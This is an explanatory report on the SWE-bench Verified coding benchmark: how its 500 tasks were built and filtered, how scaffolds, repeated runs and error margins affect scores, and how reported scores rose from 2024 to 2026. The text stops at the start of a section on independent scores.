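# SWE-bench Verified: how scores have risen, what they measure, and how to read forecasts built on them

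## What SWE-bench Verified is and what its 500 tasks contain

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI developers use to compare how well their models repair existing software. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects and that the project's developers later fixed. The model receives the written report and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to fix the problem. Automated tests that the model does not see then check the changed code. The model's score is the percentage of tasks on which every test passes.

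OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 with the academic researchers who had built its larger predecessor, SWE-bench, the year before. Developers soon began to report their scores routinely when announcing new models. At the release, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about a third of the tasks. By February 2026 the best result was 80.9%, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's post on why it had stopped reporting the benchmark. Other developers continued to report it, and the highest reported score reached 96% in July 2026. Forecasters have taken this rise as a sign of how soon AI could take over the work of software engineers. How well it supports such forecasts depends first on what kind of work the tasks contain.

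### Issues, pull requests, patches and tests

A repository holds a software project's files and the history of every change to them. Many open-source projects keep their repositories on GitHub, a website where anyone can read the code. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature can open an *issue*, which is a post on the project's public page with a title and a description. Anyone with a solution can submit a *pull request*, which is a proposed change to the code. The project's maintainers, who control the repository, review the pull request and either merge it into the project or reject it.

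The change is a *patch*, a list of lines to remove from certain files and lines to put in their place. Patches can be small. In one of the 500 tasks, Django, a toolkit for building websites, wrongly accepts usernames that end in an invisible line break. The human fix, which OpenAI published in full, replaces two lines, changing only the symbol for the end of the permitted text in each, from `$` to `\Z`.

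A *unit test* is a short program that runs one piece of the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A test for a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit might feed it 100 and check that it returns 212. Careful developers who fix a bug also add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, so that nobody brings the bug back by accident. SWE-bench relies on this habit, because a merged pull request with tests supplies a problem, a solution that the maintainers accepted, and a way to check other solutions.

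### Building the original SWE-bench

Before 2023, coding benchmarks mostly consisted of self-contained puzzles that a programmer could solve in a few lines. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed *SWE-bench* to be closer to a programmer's job, where most of the effort goes into navigating a large body of code that other people wrote. They chose twelve popular repositories from a list of the most downloaded Python packages and collected 93,139 pull requests from those repositories.

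The team discarded most of these pull requests, keeping only those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. This left 11,407 candidates. They split each one into a test patch, which contains the changes to the tests, and a *gold patch*, which contains the remaining changes and is the human-written fix. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the gold patch. Tests that failed before the fix and passed after it are *fail-to-pass* tests, which show whether a solution fixes the reported problem. Tests that passed both times are *pass-to-pass* tests, which show whether a solution has broken anything that used to work.

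Jimenez and colleagues removed every candidate that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install and run. They also removed those whose tests call a function or class that the gold patch introduced, because an outsider could not guess the name the original developer chose. This left 2,294 tasks.

The median task has an issue text of 140 words and a codebase of just under 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. Its gold patch changes about 15 lines inside a single function, though some much larger patches raise the average to 32.8 lines. One fail-to-pass test checks the repair, and 51 pass-to-pass tests check that existing behavior still works. The best model of 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a simple search program chose the files for it to read.

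### One task from bug report to verdict

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. One of its functions, `kernS`, turns text such as `(2*x)/(x-1)` into a formula the library can work with. A user found that this exact text made the function crash, and opened an issue containing little more than the error message and three lines of code that reproduce the crash. According to the message, the program had used the variable `kern` before giving it a value.

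For this task, a model gets the issue text and the SymPy repository as it was before the repair. It has to find `kernS` among well over a thousand files, work out when the variable stays empty, and edit the code. The actions available to it, such as searching files or running the program, depend on the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. When the model stops, its edits become the submitted patch.

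The grading software then restores the repository to its old state, installs it, adds the test patch, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. In this task the fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on the text from the issue and checks that it returns the formula 2x/(x−1). The call crashes on the original code, so the test fails unless the model's patch fixes the fault. The software also runs the pass-to-pass tests, and Jimenez and colleagues count a task as solved only if every test on both lists passes. A patch that fixes the crash but makes a pass-to-pass test fail therefore scores the same as an empty patch.

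### Why OpenAI made a smaller set

The August 2024 release came out of OpenAI's safety work. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models, the company used SWE-bench as one measure of how well a model could act on its own. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives three reasons why SWE-bench underestimated this ability: some tests rejected correct solutions, many issue texts didn't make clear what the solution should be, and the software environment for some tasks was so hard to set up reliably that tests could fail whatever the model did. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates for a company that wants to notice when a model crosses a risk threshold.

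A task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, is a severe example. A user reported that one function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, though a sensible engineer might have made it work instead. The hidden test passes only if the function issues a warning about the retirement in the exact words the maintainers agreed on in the pull request discussion, which the model can't see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible, which seems fair.

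OpenAI and the SWE-bench team repaired the environments by building new grading software that runs each task in a container, a sealed and preconfigured copy of the system it needs. People had to check the issue texts and tests for faults, so OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to examine 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully, and each applicant had to pass a trial based on those. Three people then reviewed each task separately.

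OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* set out two main questions. Reviewers had to judge whether the issue text alone, without links or later discussion, gave an experienced engineer enough to go on. They also had to judge whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution. They answered each on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear about what a solution requires | Accept all possible solutions |
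| 1 | Some gaps, but one sensible reading | Accept most correct solutions, may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, with room for several readings | Reject some reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue |

Labels 2 and 3 counted as severe. Reviewers could also flag any other serious defect, such as tests that a model could easily trick. When the three reviewers disagreed, OpenAI took the worst label, so one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task.

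Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an underspecified issue text and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, 68.3% of the tasks were removed, so at least 31% must have been flagged for both problems. Unfair tests were the most common problem, and other problems alone can account for only about 7 percentage points of the 68.3%. Roughly 540 tasks remained. OpenAI took as many as it could of those that reviewers expected to need more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

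GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified with the best scaffold that OpenAI tried. Some of that gain certainly came from a shift towards quicker tasks. To check whether the shift explained all of it, OpenAI compared scores within each band of estimated difficulty. If the filter had only changed the mix of tasks, those scores would have stayed the same. They rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which hold most of the tasks. That fits the removal of impossible tasks, but it probably also reflects that a well-written issue is easier to act on than a poor one, even when both are solvable.

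### How far three reviewers agree

The word "Verified" suggests more certainty than the review could provide. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the technology company Huawei, used the labels OpenAI had published to measure how closely the reviewers agreed. Its measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they rely on a set of labels. The reviewers reached 0.41 on the tests and 0.24 on the clarity of the issue texts (0.21 in another passage of the paper).

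Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the campaign took about 2,265 hours of engineers' time, or some 27 minutes per review. They also applied the same rubric themselves to 840 tasks from a different collection. Seven researchers with training in software engineering spent about 882 hours on it over seven weeks and met at least weekly to discuss disagreements, but they never reached the threshold either. They conclude that "clear enough" and "fair enough" are judgements on which competent engineers differ.

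OpenAI used the worst of the reviewers' labels for each task, which makes it less likely that a defective task is kept but more likely that a sound one is thrown out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three reviewers work independently, and that each wrongly objects to 20% of sound tasks and spots 60% of defective ones. Together they would throw out 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the sound tasks and miss 0.4³, or about 6%, of the defective ones. Later audits did find faulty tasks among the 500.

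### How large the tasks are

Brand and Denain (2025) give the fullest description of the finished set in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. To judge the size of the tasks, they relied on the last part of OpenAI's questionnaire, in which reviewers estimated how long a fix would take an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. Reviewers had to count the time for understanding the problem, finding a solution and writing the code.

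| Estimated time to fix | Tasks | Share | Average lines changed in the gold patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | under 1% | not given |

About nine in ten tasks would take somebody who knows the code less than an hour. In OpenAI's rubric, an example of the shortest kind of task is adding some assertions (lines that make a program stop if a condition does not hold) to a function. Examples of the one-to-four-hour kind are substantially rewriting a function and editing several files. The figures in the table imply that, excluding the three longest tasks, the average task changes about 13 or 14 lines, less than half the average for the original SWE-bench.

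The tasks are just as uniform in the kind of work they involve. Brand and Denain cite an analysis by Amazon that classes 87% of them as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In 78% of the tasks, the fix changes only functions and not the larger structures called classes. Some issue texts suggest a fix. Other researchers have called this a leak of the solution, but Brand and Denain disagree because many projects ask people who report a bug to suggest a fix, so a benchmark of real reports will contain such suggestions. That seems a sound defence of the benchmark's realism, but the suggestions do make those tasks easier, and Brand and Denain accept that readers of the scores should bear this in mind.

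### Which projects they come from, and when

Django alone supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks. The five largest projects (Django, SymPy, scikit-learn, the plotting library Matplotlib and the documentation tool Sphinx) account for more than 80%, while the five smallest contribute about 8%. The same large projects made up 80% of the original 2,294 tasks, but Django's share was then 37%, so its tasks must have passed the review at a higher rate than most. A model that is good at Django has a large advantage on this benchmark, and a score is weak evidence of how well a model handles, for example, Flask, a smaller web toolkit that had only 11 tasks in the original set.

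The tasks are also old. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and Brand and Denain found some that went back twelve years. One Django task from 2019 deals with the move from Python 2 to Python 3, which was then almost over. Engineers do have to maintain code of that age, and the fixes Brand and Denain looked at still work in current Python. But newer habits, such as the wide use of type hints (notes in the code on what kind of data a function expects), hardly appear. Because nobody adds new tasks to the set, the repositories, issues and fixes were all public for years before companies trained the models now being tested, so the models may have memorized some of the answers.

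### METR's check of the time estimates

The time bands are guesses by people who read a task but did not solve it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wanted to check them because it aimed to express what models can do in terms of how long the same work takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR paid contract engineers to attempt six of the tasks, in seven timed runs.

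Four of the six tasks came from the under-15-minute band, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean, an average that is less affected by one very long run, is 32.9 minutes, while METR had assigned the band a midpoint of 3.9 minutes. The other two tasks came from the one-to-four-hour band, and both took between two and three hours, within the estimated range.

A likely explanation is that OpenAI's reviewers imagined an engineer who already knew the codebase, while METR's contractors were new to it. In a separate experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from one of METR's own repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A newcomer has to find the right file and learn the local conventions, which adds a similar amount of time to short and long repairs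 and so makes up a much larger share of the short ones. Some of the extra time on short tasks may also have gone to reading the instructions and working out how to submit, which took up between a quarter and three quarters of the time when METR watched recordings of contractors on other tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

Six tasks are about 1% of the benchmark, and Brand and Denain rightly warn against relying on them, but the gap for the easy tasks is large and its cause is plausible. The "39% under 15 minutes" figure is best read as applying to people who know the project. For someone competent but new to the project, many of those tasks probably take half an hour or more, and the difference between easy and hard tasks is smaller than the labels suggest. Estimates that convert scores on this benchmark into hours of human work have the same distortion.

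### What the selection leaves out

Brand and Denain describe SWE-bench Verified as a narrow slice of software engineering. It is narrow mostly because solutions must be graded automatically. A task can be included only if its issue text determines what a correct solution does, and if tests written for one solution also accept other correct ones. Small, isolated bugs meet these conditions, but much of engineers' everyday work does not.

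Vague requests are the clearest omission from the benchmark. An engineer who gets one asks what the sender meant, or relies on knowing the product and its users. OpenAI told its reviewers to assume that nobody could ask for clarification, then removed every task in which any reviewer found real ambiguity. A person with more context could have solved some of those tasks.

Several of the filters made new features less likely to be included. A feature usually brings new functions, and Jimenez and colleagues had already excluded tests that call newly introduced functions. There are also more ways to implement a feature than to fix a bug, so a feature's tests are more likely to reject a reasonable solution. Project labels on the issues in the original set give a rough idea of the effect. In that set, 442 labels marked bugs and 167 marked features, a ratio of less than three to one, while in Amazon's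 classification of the Verified tasks the ratio is nearly ten to one. The two counts use different methods, and most labels in the original set fell into neither group, so the comparison can show little more than the direction of the effect.

Larger tasks also became rarer. In OpenAI's sample of 1,699 tasks, about 377 (22%) were estimated to take more than an hour. Only 45 of these are in the final set, although OpenAI included as many as it could. That is roughly one in eight, compared with more than one in three of the shorter tasks. Design work had little chance of being included, because deciding how to divide a system into parts, or whether to build something in the first place, doesn't turn a failing test into a passing one.

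Other gaps exist because the team could collect only public code and collected only Python. Brand and Denain point out that most software engineers work on private codebases that are not in any model's training data. The SWE-bench team has since built companion sets that fill some of these gaps. The SWE-bench site lists one with 300 tasks in nine programming languages and another with 480 tasks whose issues include images. Neither counts towards a Verified score.

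### What a near-perfect score would show

In June 2025, when models were still well short of solving every task, Brand and Denain wrote that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories without help. They added that engineers could then spend their time on work the benchmark leaves out, such as designing systems and developing new features.

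This claim is modest by the standards of the debate, but it may still be slightly too generous. It covers Python repositories in general, while the evidence comes from twelve famous ones, and the same review rates the risk that models saw the tasks in training as high. The review also took the tasks to be mostly sound, estimating that 5% to 10% were defective. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports the organisation's own test results, still carries that estimate but now also has the label "Flawed". A cautious version of the 2025 claim would cover only small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects. A score on these 500 tasks does not measure how much of an engineer's week such bugs take up.

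## How a model's run becomes a percentage

The 500 tasks come with hidden tests and software to run them, but whoever tests a model decides which tools it gets, how long it may work, how many attempts it has, and what to do about tasks that won't run on the available computers. Some of these choices have changed scores by more than the difference between one model and its successor.

### A run under Epoch AI's setup

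Epoch AI starts each task in a bare Linux container with no network connection, so the model can't look up the fix online. Epoch AI also deletes all repository history from after the issue, because that history contains the human fix.

The model first receives a prompt with the issue text, a description of its tools and the amount of text it may process. The prompt also tells it not to modify the tests. A model that renamed a function and updated the visible tests to match would fail, even if the change was sensible, because the hidden tests still call the function by its old name.

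Epoch AI provides three tools. One runs commands in bash, the standard Linux command line, which lets the model search files or run programs. The other two edit files, one in a format associated with Anthropic's models and the other in a format associated with OpenAI's. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and requests an action, and the scaffold carries out the action and returns the output along with the model's remaining budget.

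In 2024, Anthropic published an example of such a loop with its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The model looked through the repository, then wrote and ran a short script that reproduced the bug. It then edited the source code and ran the script again to check the fix. This took 12 steps, while some other tasks took more than 100.

Long runs are expensive because the scaffold sends the model the whole history again at every turn. Models process text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 200,000 tokens long after 100 turns, but the model has read about 10 million tokens in total. Most of those are *cached*, meaning the provider has already processed and stored them. Epoch AI allows 20 million tokens of cached reading and 2 million of everything else, including the model's reasoning. A model that passes either limit has to submit its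 work as it stands. Epoch AI has seen this happen only when something went badly wrong, such as a model getting stuck in a loop.

When the model stops, the scaffold collects its edits as a patch, and the grading software runs the hidden tests as in the SymPy example above. Anthropic found that some of its model's tasks were marked as failed even though the model had behaved correctly, because the environment was faulty or the software had tried to install a patch twice.

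### The SWE-bench team's minimal alternative

The SWE-bench team tests models with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold whose core is about 100 lines of Python, according to the SWE-agent project. The model's only tool is bash, so it has to edit files with shell commands. Each command runs independently, according to the copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms, so the scaffold doesn't have to keep a shell session open between steps.

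The team uses one configuration for every model and, according to the SWE-bench site, doesn't tune it to raise scores. The scaffold has changed, however. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's ordinary text, while version 2 has the model request them through its built-in tool-calling format. Version 1 also set the *temperature* (how randomly the model chooses each token) to zero where the model allowed it, while version 2 doesn't set it. The team warns that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

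Using the same scaffold for every model is fair in one sense, but that scaffold may suit some models better than others. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and testing leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. Tailoring the scaffold to each model makes comparison difficult and risks fitting the scaffold to the benchmark.

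### How much the scaffold moves the score

Brand and Denain collected three early examples of one model getting very different scores. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, adds two recent examples on its *SWE-bench Verified* page (2026). It used mini-SWE-agent for nearly all its runs but also ran a few models inside commercial coding products.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
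|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's 2025 setup) | 57.6% (Agentless, run by DeepSeek) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% (simple scaffold) | 70.2% (custom scaffold) |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% (Factory), 76.4% (Codex) | 82.6% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.8% (Claude Code) | 88.6% (mini-SWE-agent) |

The DeepSeek gap is the largest, and Brand and Denain give a likely reason. In their runs, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, which made the attempt fail regardless of what the model knew about the bug. Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps, so the model never has to choose a tool. The 33% probably depended largely on how well DeepSeek's model handled an unfamiliar interface.

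Newer models are better at using tools, but their scores still depend on the scaffold. *Why benchmarking is hard* puts the difference between scaffolds at up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, and calls the scaffold the biggest single influence on the result. How the evaluator accesses the model has a smaller effect. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% from its newer programming interface, and Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found a gap of up to 1.2 points between companies hosting the same Claude model.

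Surprisingly, the commercial products in the table scored lower than a 100-line loop. They also used less time and money per task. GPT-5.5 took about seven minutes and $1.36 per task in mini-SWE-agent, but under two minutes and $0.65 in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 shows the same pattern. The products may have stopped earlier or used a lower *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much a model writes to itself before it acts. On a different benchmark, CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found the reverse, with GPT-5.4 scoring higher in Codex than in a scaffold that offered only a command line. A more elaborate scaffold therefore doesn't consistently produce higher or lower scores.

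The effect of reasoning effort is hard to see in small tests. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard run at Princeton University, uses only 50 of the tasks. The best score there for OpenAI's o4-mini is 54% at low effort and 50% at high effort. Thinking longer is unlikely to have made the model worse. The difference is only two tasks, and two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 on the same leaderboard, at a single setting, differed by 14 points.

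### Epoch AI's upgrade of February 2026

A better scaffold can easily be mistaken for a better model. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, environments and token limits and retested key models. The same models performed "significantly" better, according to its changelog, which doesn't give a figure. Epoch AI's default chart now leaves out the older results, but anyone who combines them with the new ones will see a jump that isn't due to progress in AI.

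The upgrade did not close the gap between Epoch AI's scores and developers' own figures. GPT-5.1 scored 68% at Epoch AI, compared with the 76.3% OpenAI had reported, according to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The post attributes the whole gap to the scaffold. That may be too simple, since OpenAI could also have used a different reasoning effort or set of tasks. Vals AI used a different scaffold from Epoch AI's, mini-SWE-agent, and got 69.8% for GPT-5.1, which is within two points of Epoch AI's score and well below OpenAI's.

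### One attempt or several

Most published scores are *pass@1*, the share of tasks a model solves with one attempt at each. A scaffold can also have the model write several patches and submit the most promising one. It can't use the hidden tests to choose, so it might use the project's visible tests or a second model that ranks the patches.

Making parallel attempts and ranking them can raise a model's score by several points. *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a set of notes on Anthropic's releases, reports that this method raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 63.7% to 70.3%, so the "custom scaffold" in the table above was largely extra attempts. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* gives scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 77.2% without the method and 82.0% with it. Trae, a coding product, solved between 60.6% and 62.6% of the tasks with single attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 70.6% with its full system.

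Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports that one small open model scored 42.2% with a single attempt, 59% when a selection method picked one patch from several attempts, and 71.0% on *pass@16*, which counts a task as solved if any of 16 attempts passes the hidden tests. Developers fixing real bugs don't have hidden tests to check against, so pass@16 is a ceiling on what selection could achieve. The 12 points between 59% and 71% represent tasks that the model could solve but for which the selection method missed the right patch.

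Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, also measured the opposite quantity, *pass^k*, which is the chance that all of *k* attempts succeed. Suppose a model makes *m* attempts at a task and *c* of them pass. For *k* attempts drawn at random from the *m*,

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With five passes in ten attempts and *k* = 2, the first is 78% and the second 22%. The benchmark figure is the average over all tasks. Devstral-2, a model from the French company Mistral, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Someone who needs a dependable tool should care about the 49%.

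### Tasks left out

Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks. The other 16 don't work reliably on its computers, often because their tests need a network connection or their required software versions conflict. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then repaired the rest for later models.

A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that omitting tasks has a much smaller effect in practice. Leaving out Epoch's 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and at least one model had already solved 11 of the 16.

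Comparing percentages based on different task totals can distort results more than leaving out the missing tasks. Anthropic's 63.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a share of 489 tasks. The same number of solved tasks is 62.3% of 500, which is probably where the lower figure in the table comes from. The higher figure of about 70% appears to use 489 tasks, so the custom scaffold's gain was 6.6 points when both scores use that total, rather than the 8 points implied by the table.

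### Why identical runs give different scores

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so a single run's score is often a point or two from the model's average.

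A model can give different outputs on the same task even at temperature zero, which should in theory make it repeat itself exactly. Small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change which of two closely ranked tokens it picks. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model trying to add a feature to Django began with the same 93 tokens both times before the runs diverged. In one run, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

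Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the evaluator measures. With one of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-Preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

Averaging several runs is the better remedy. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about nine runs of each system to reliably detect a real improvement of two points, and about 36 to detect one point. Anthropic's 81.42% for Claude Opus 4.6 was an average of 25 trials, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*. A single run on 500 tasks could not have produced that score, because it can only produce multiples of 0.2%.

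A model can score about the same on every run while solving some different tasks each time. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4 six times on a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. The model solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks in each run, but across all six runs it solved 32.7% of them at least once.

### The margin of error

Averaging over runs leaves a second source of chance, which is the choice of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks in a single run, the standard error is

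SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With 500 tasks and a score of 80%, the standard error is 1.79 points and the margin about 3.5. At 95% the margin is about 1.9. It shrinks near the ceiling because nearly every task has the same outcome.

This margin covers both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, and repeated runs reduce only the second. Devstral-2's 63.5% has a standard error of about 2.15 points for a single run, and its scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Variances add, so the choice of tasks accounts for 2.15² − 1.1², or about 3.4 of the total variance of 4.6. Averaging ten runs cuts the variance between runs from 1.2 to 0.12, which lowers the 95% margin from 4.2 points to 3.7. Even a thousand runs would leave it at about 3.6. For someone who cares only about these 500 tasks, the choice of tasks is irrelevant,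 and averaging can remove nearly all the error. Few people care only about these tasks, since the score is meant to show how well a model fixes bugs in general.

Even 3.5 points is probably too small a margin of error for bugs in general, because the formula assumes that tasks are independent, and tasks from the same project, such as the many from Django, are not. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error three times as large on one reading test, but only 10% larger on another. The correction for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from twelve projects of very unequal size, could be large.

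Comparisons between two models are more precise when both attempt the same tasks. Suppose one model solves 400 of the 500 tasks and another solves 410. If we treat the results as separate samples, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of 4.9 points. But both models will solve many of the same tasks, and those tasks don't help show which model is better. If the first model alone solves 20 tasks and the second alone solves 30, the margin falls to 2.8 points. If those counts are 5 and 15, it falls to 1.7 points, and the 2-point lead is statistically significant. This calculation requires a list of the tasks each model passed, not just their overall percentages.

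Even this doesn't help much when scores are close to 100%. In September 2026 Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's table with 97.0%, or 485 of the 500 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol was third with 481. Suppose Claude solved every task that GPT-5.6 Sol did, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the same model solved all four tasks on which they differed.

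### When two scores can be compared

In February 2026 the SWE-bench team ran current models through mini-SWE-agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the run because the results did not come from the labs themselves. *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (gu-log, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 75.6%. Vals AI, which also used mini-SWE-agent, reported 76.4% for Opus 4.5 and 78.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's own figures put Opus 4.6 half a point ahead, after a change to the prompt. All three gaps are well within the margin of error for separate samples, so none shows which model is better at fixing bugs.

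Two published scores can be compared directly if both models were run with the same version of the same scaffold, similar limits on effort, and the same number of attempts. Both scores should also cover the same tasks, or at least count missing tasks in the same way. Even then, the gap between them has to exceed the margin of error to indicate a real difference. For single runs near 80%, that margin is about 5 points without task-by-task results and perhaps 2 or 3 with them.

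Scores that two developers report for their own models rarely meet these conditions. OpenAI's and Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5.1 differ by 8 points, which shows roughly how much the setup alone can change a score at that level. When two companies each test their own model in their own way, a lead of less than 8 points is weak evidence that the leading model is better.

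## How scores rose from 2024 to 2026

The best score that AI companies reported for their own models rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 96.0% in July 2026. It increased quickly for a year, more slowly in the autumn of 2025, and then not at all for more than four months, until one model raised it by 13 points.

### The record scores

Companies usually publish these scores in a new model's launch post or *system card*, a document describing how they tested the model. The latest figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The table shows the main steps in the record and includes only scores from a single attempt at each task.

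| Announced | Model | Score | Measured by | Scaffold or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI | Agentless, single run |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 49.0% | Anthropic | Command line and file editor |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | Anthropic | Command line and file editor; 63.7% of the 489 tasks it ran |
| April 2025 | o3 | 69.1% | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal scaffold |
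| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | Anthropic | Command line and file editor |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | OpenAI | 477 tasks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | Anthropic | Command line and file editor |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Anthropic | All 500 tasks |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Anthropic | Model open only to selected partners |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 | 95.5%, 95.0% | Anthropic | Maximum effort, average of five runs |
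| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | Anthropic | Maximum effort, average of five runs |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This may explain the half-point difference between their scores, although a difference that small could also be due to chance.

The starting score is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI ran its May 2024 version of GPT-4o only once with each scaffold, using documented or default settings. Some later records were set by small margins. GPT-5 scored 0.4 points higher than the 74.5% Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1 two days earlier, but on a set with 23 fewer tasks.

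Anthropic reported scores of 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, using several attempts per task and a method for choosing among them. If the table included these scores, the record would pass 80% six months earlier. It would also stay flat for longer, because no reported score exceeded 82.0% until April 2026.

Unreleased models are another complication. OpenAI announced 71.7% for an early version of o3 in December 2024, but the version it released four months later scored 69.1%. If the early version counts, the record jumped by more than 20 points in two months and then hardly moved until the summer of 2025.

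### A fast year, a standstill and a jump

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the record rose by 41.7 points, or about 3.5 points a month. The first six months added 29 points and the next six added fewer than 13. Claude Opus 4.5 scored six points higher than GPT-5 a little over three months later.

Scores then stopped rising. OpenAI reported 80.0% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and its comparison table listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, at 80.6%. The three scores were within a point of each other, and none beat the 80.9% from November. Anthropic also got 81.4% for Opus 4.6 by changing the prompt, but a half-point gain is too small to count as progress. When OpenAI stopped using the benchmark that February, it cited the slowdown and asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks.

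Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, failing about 30 of the 500 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had failed about 95, so failures fell by roughly two-thirds with a single announcement. The earlier drop from 334 failures with GPT-4o to about 95 with Opus 4.5 was proportionally similar but took 15 months.

Over the standstill and the jump combined, scores rose 13 points in about four and a half months. That is roughly 3 points a month, close to the average of 2.7 from August 2024 to July 2026. The jump may therefore look abrupt at least partly because of when companies chose to announce their models, and the independent scores support this explanation.

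### Developers' scores and independent scores

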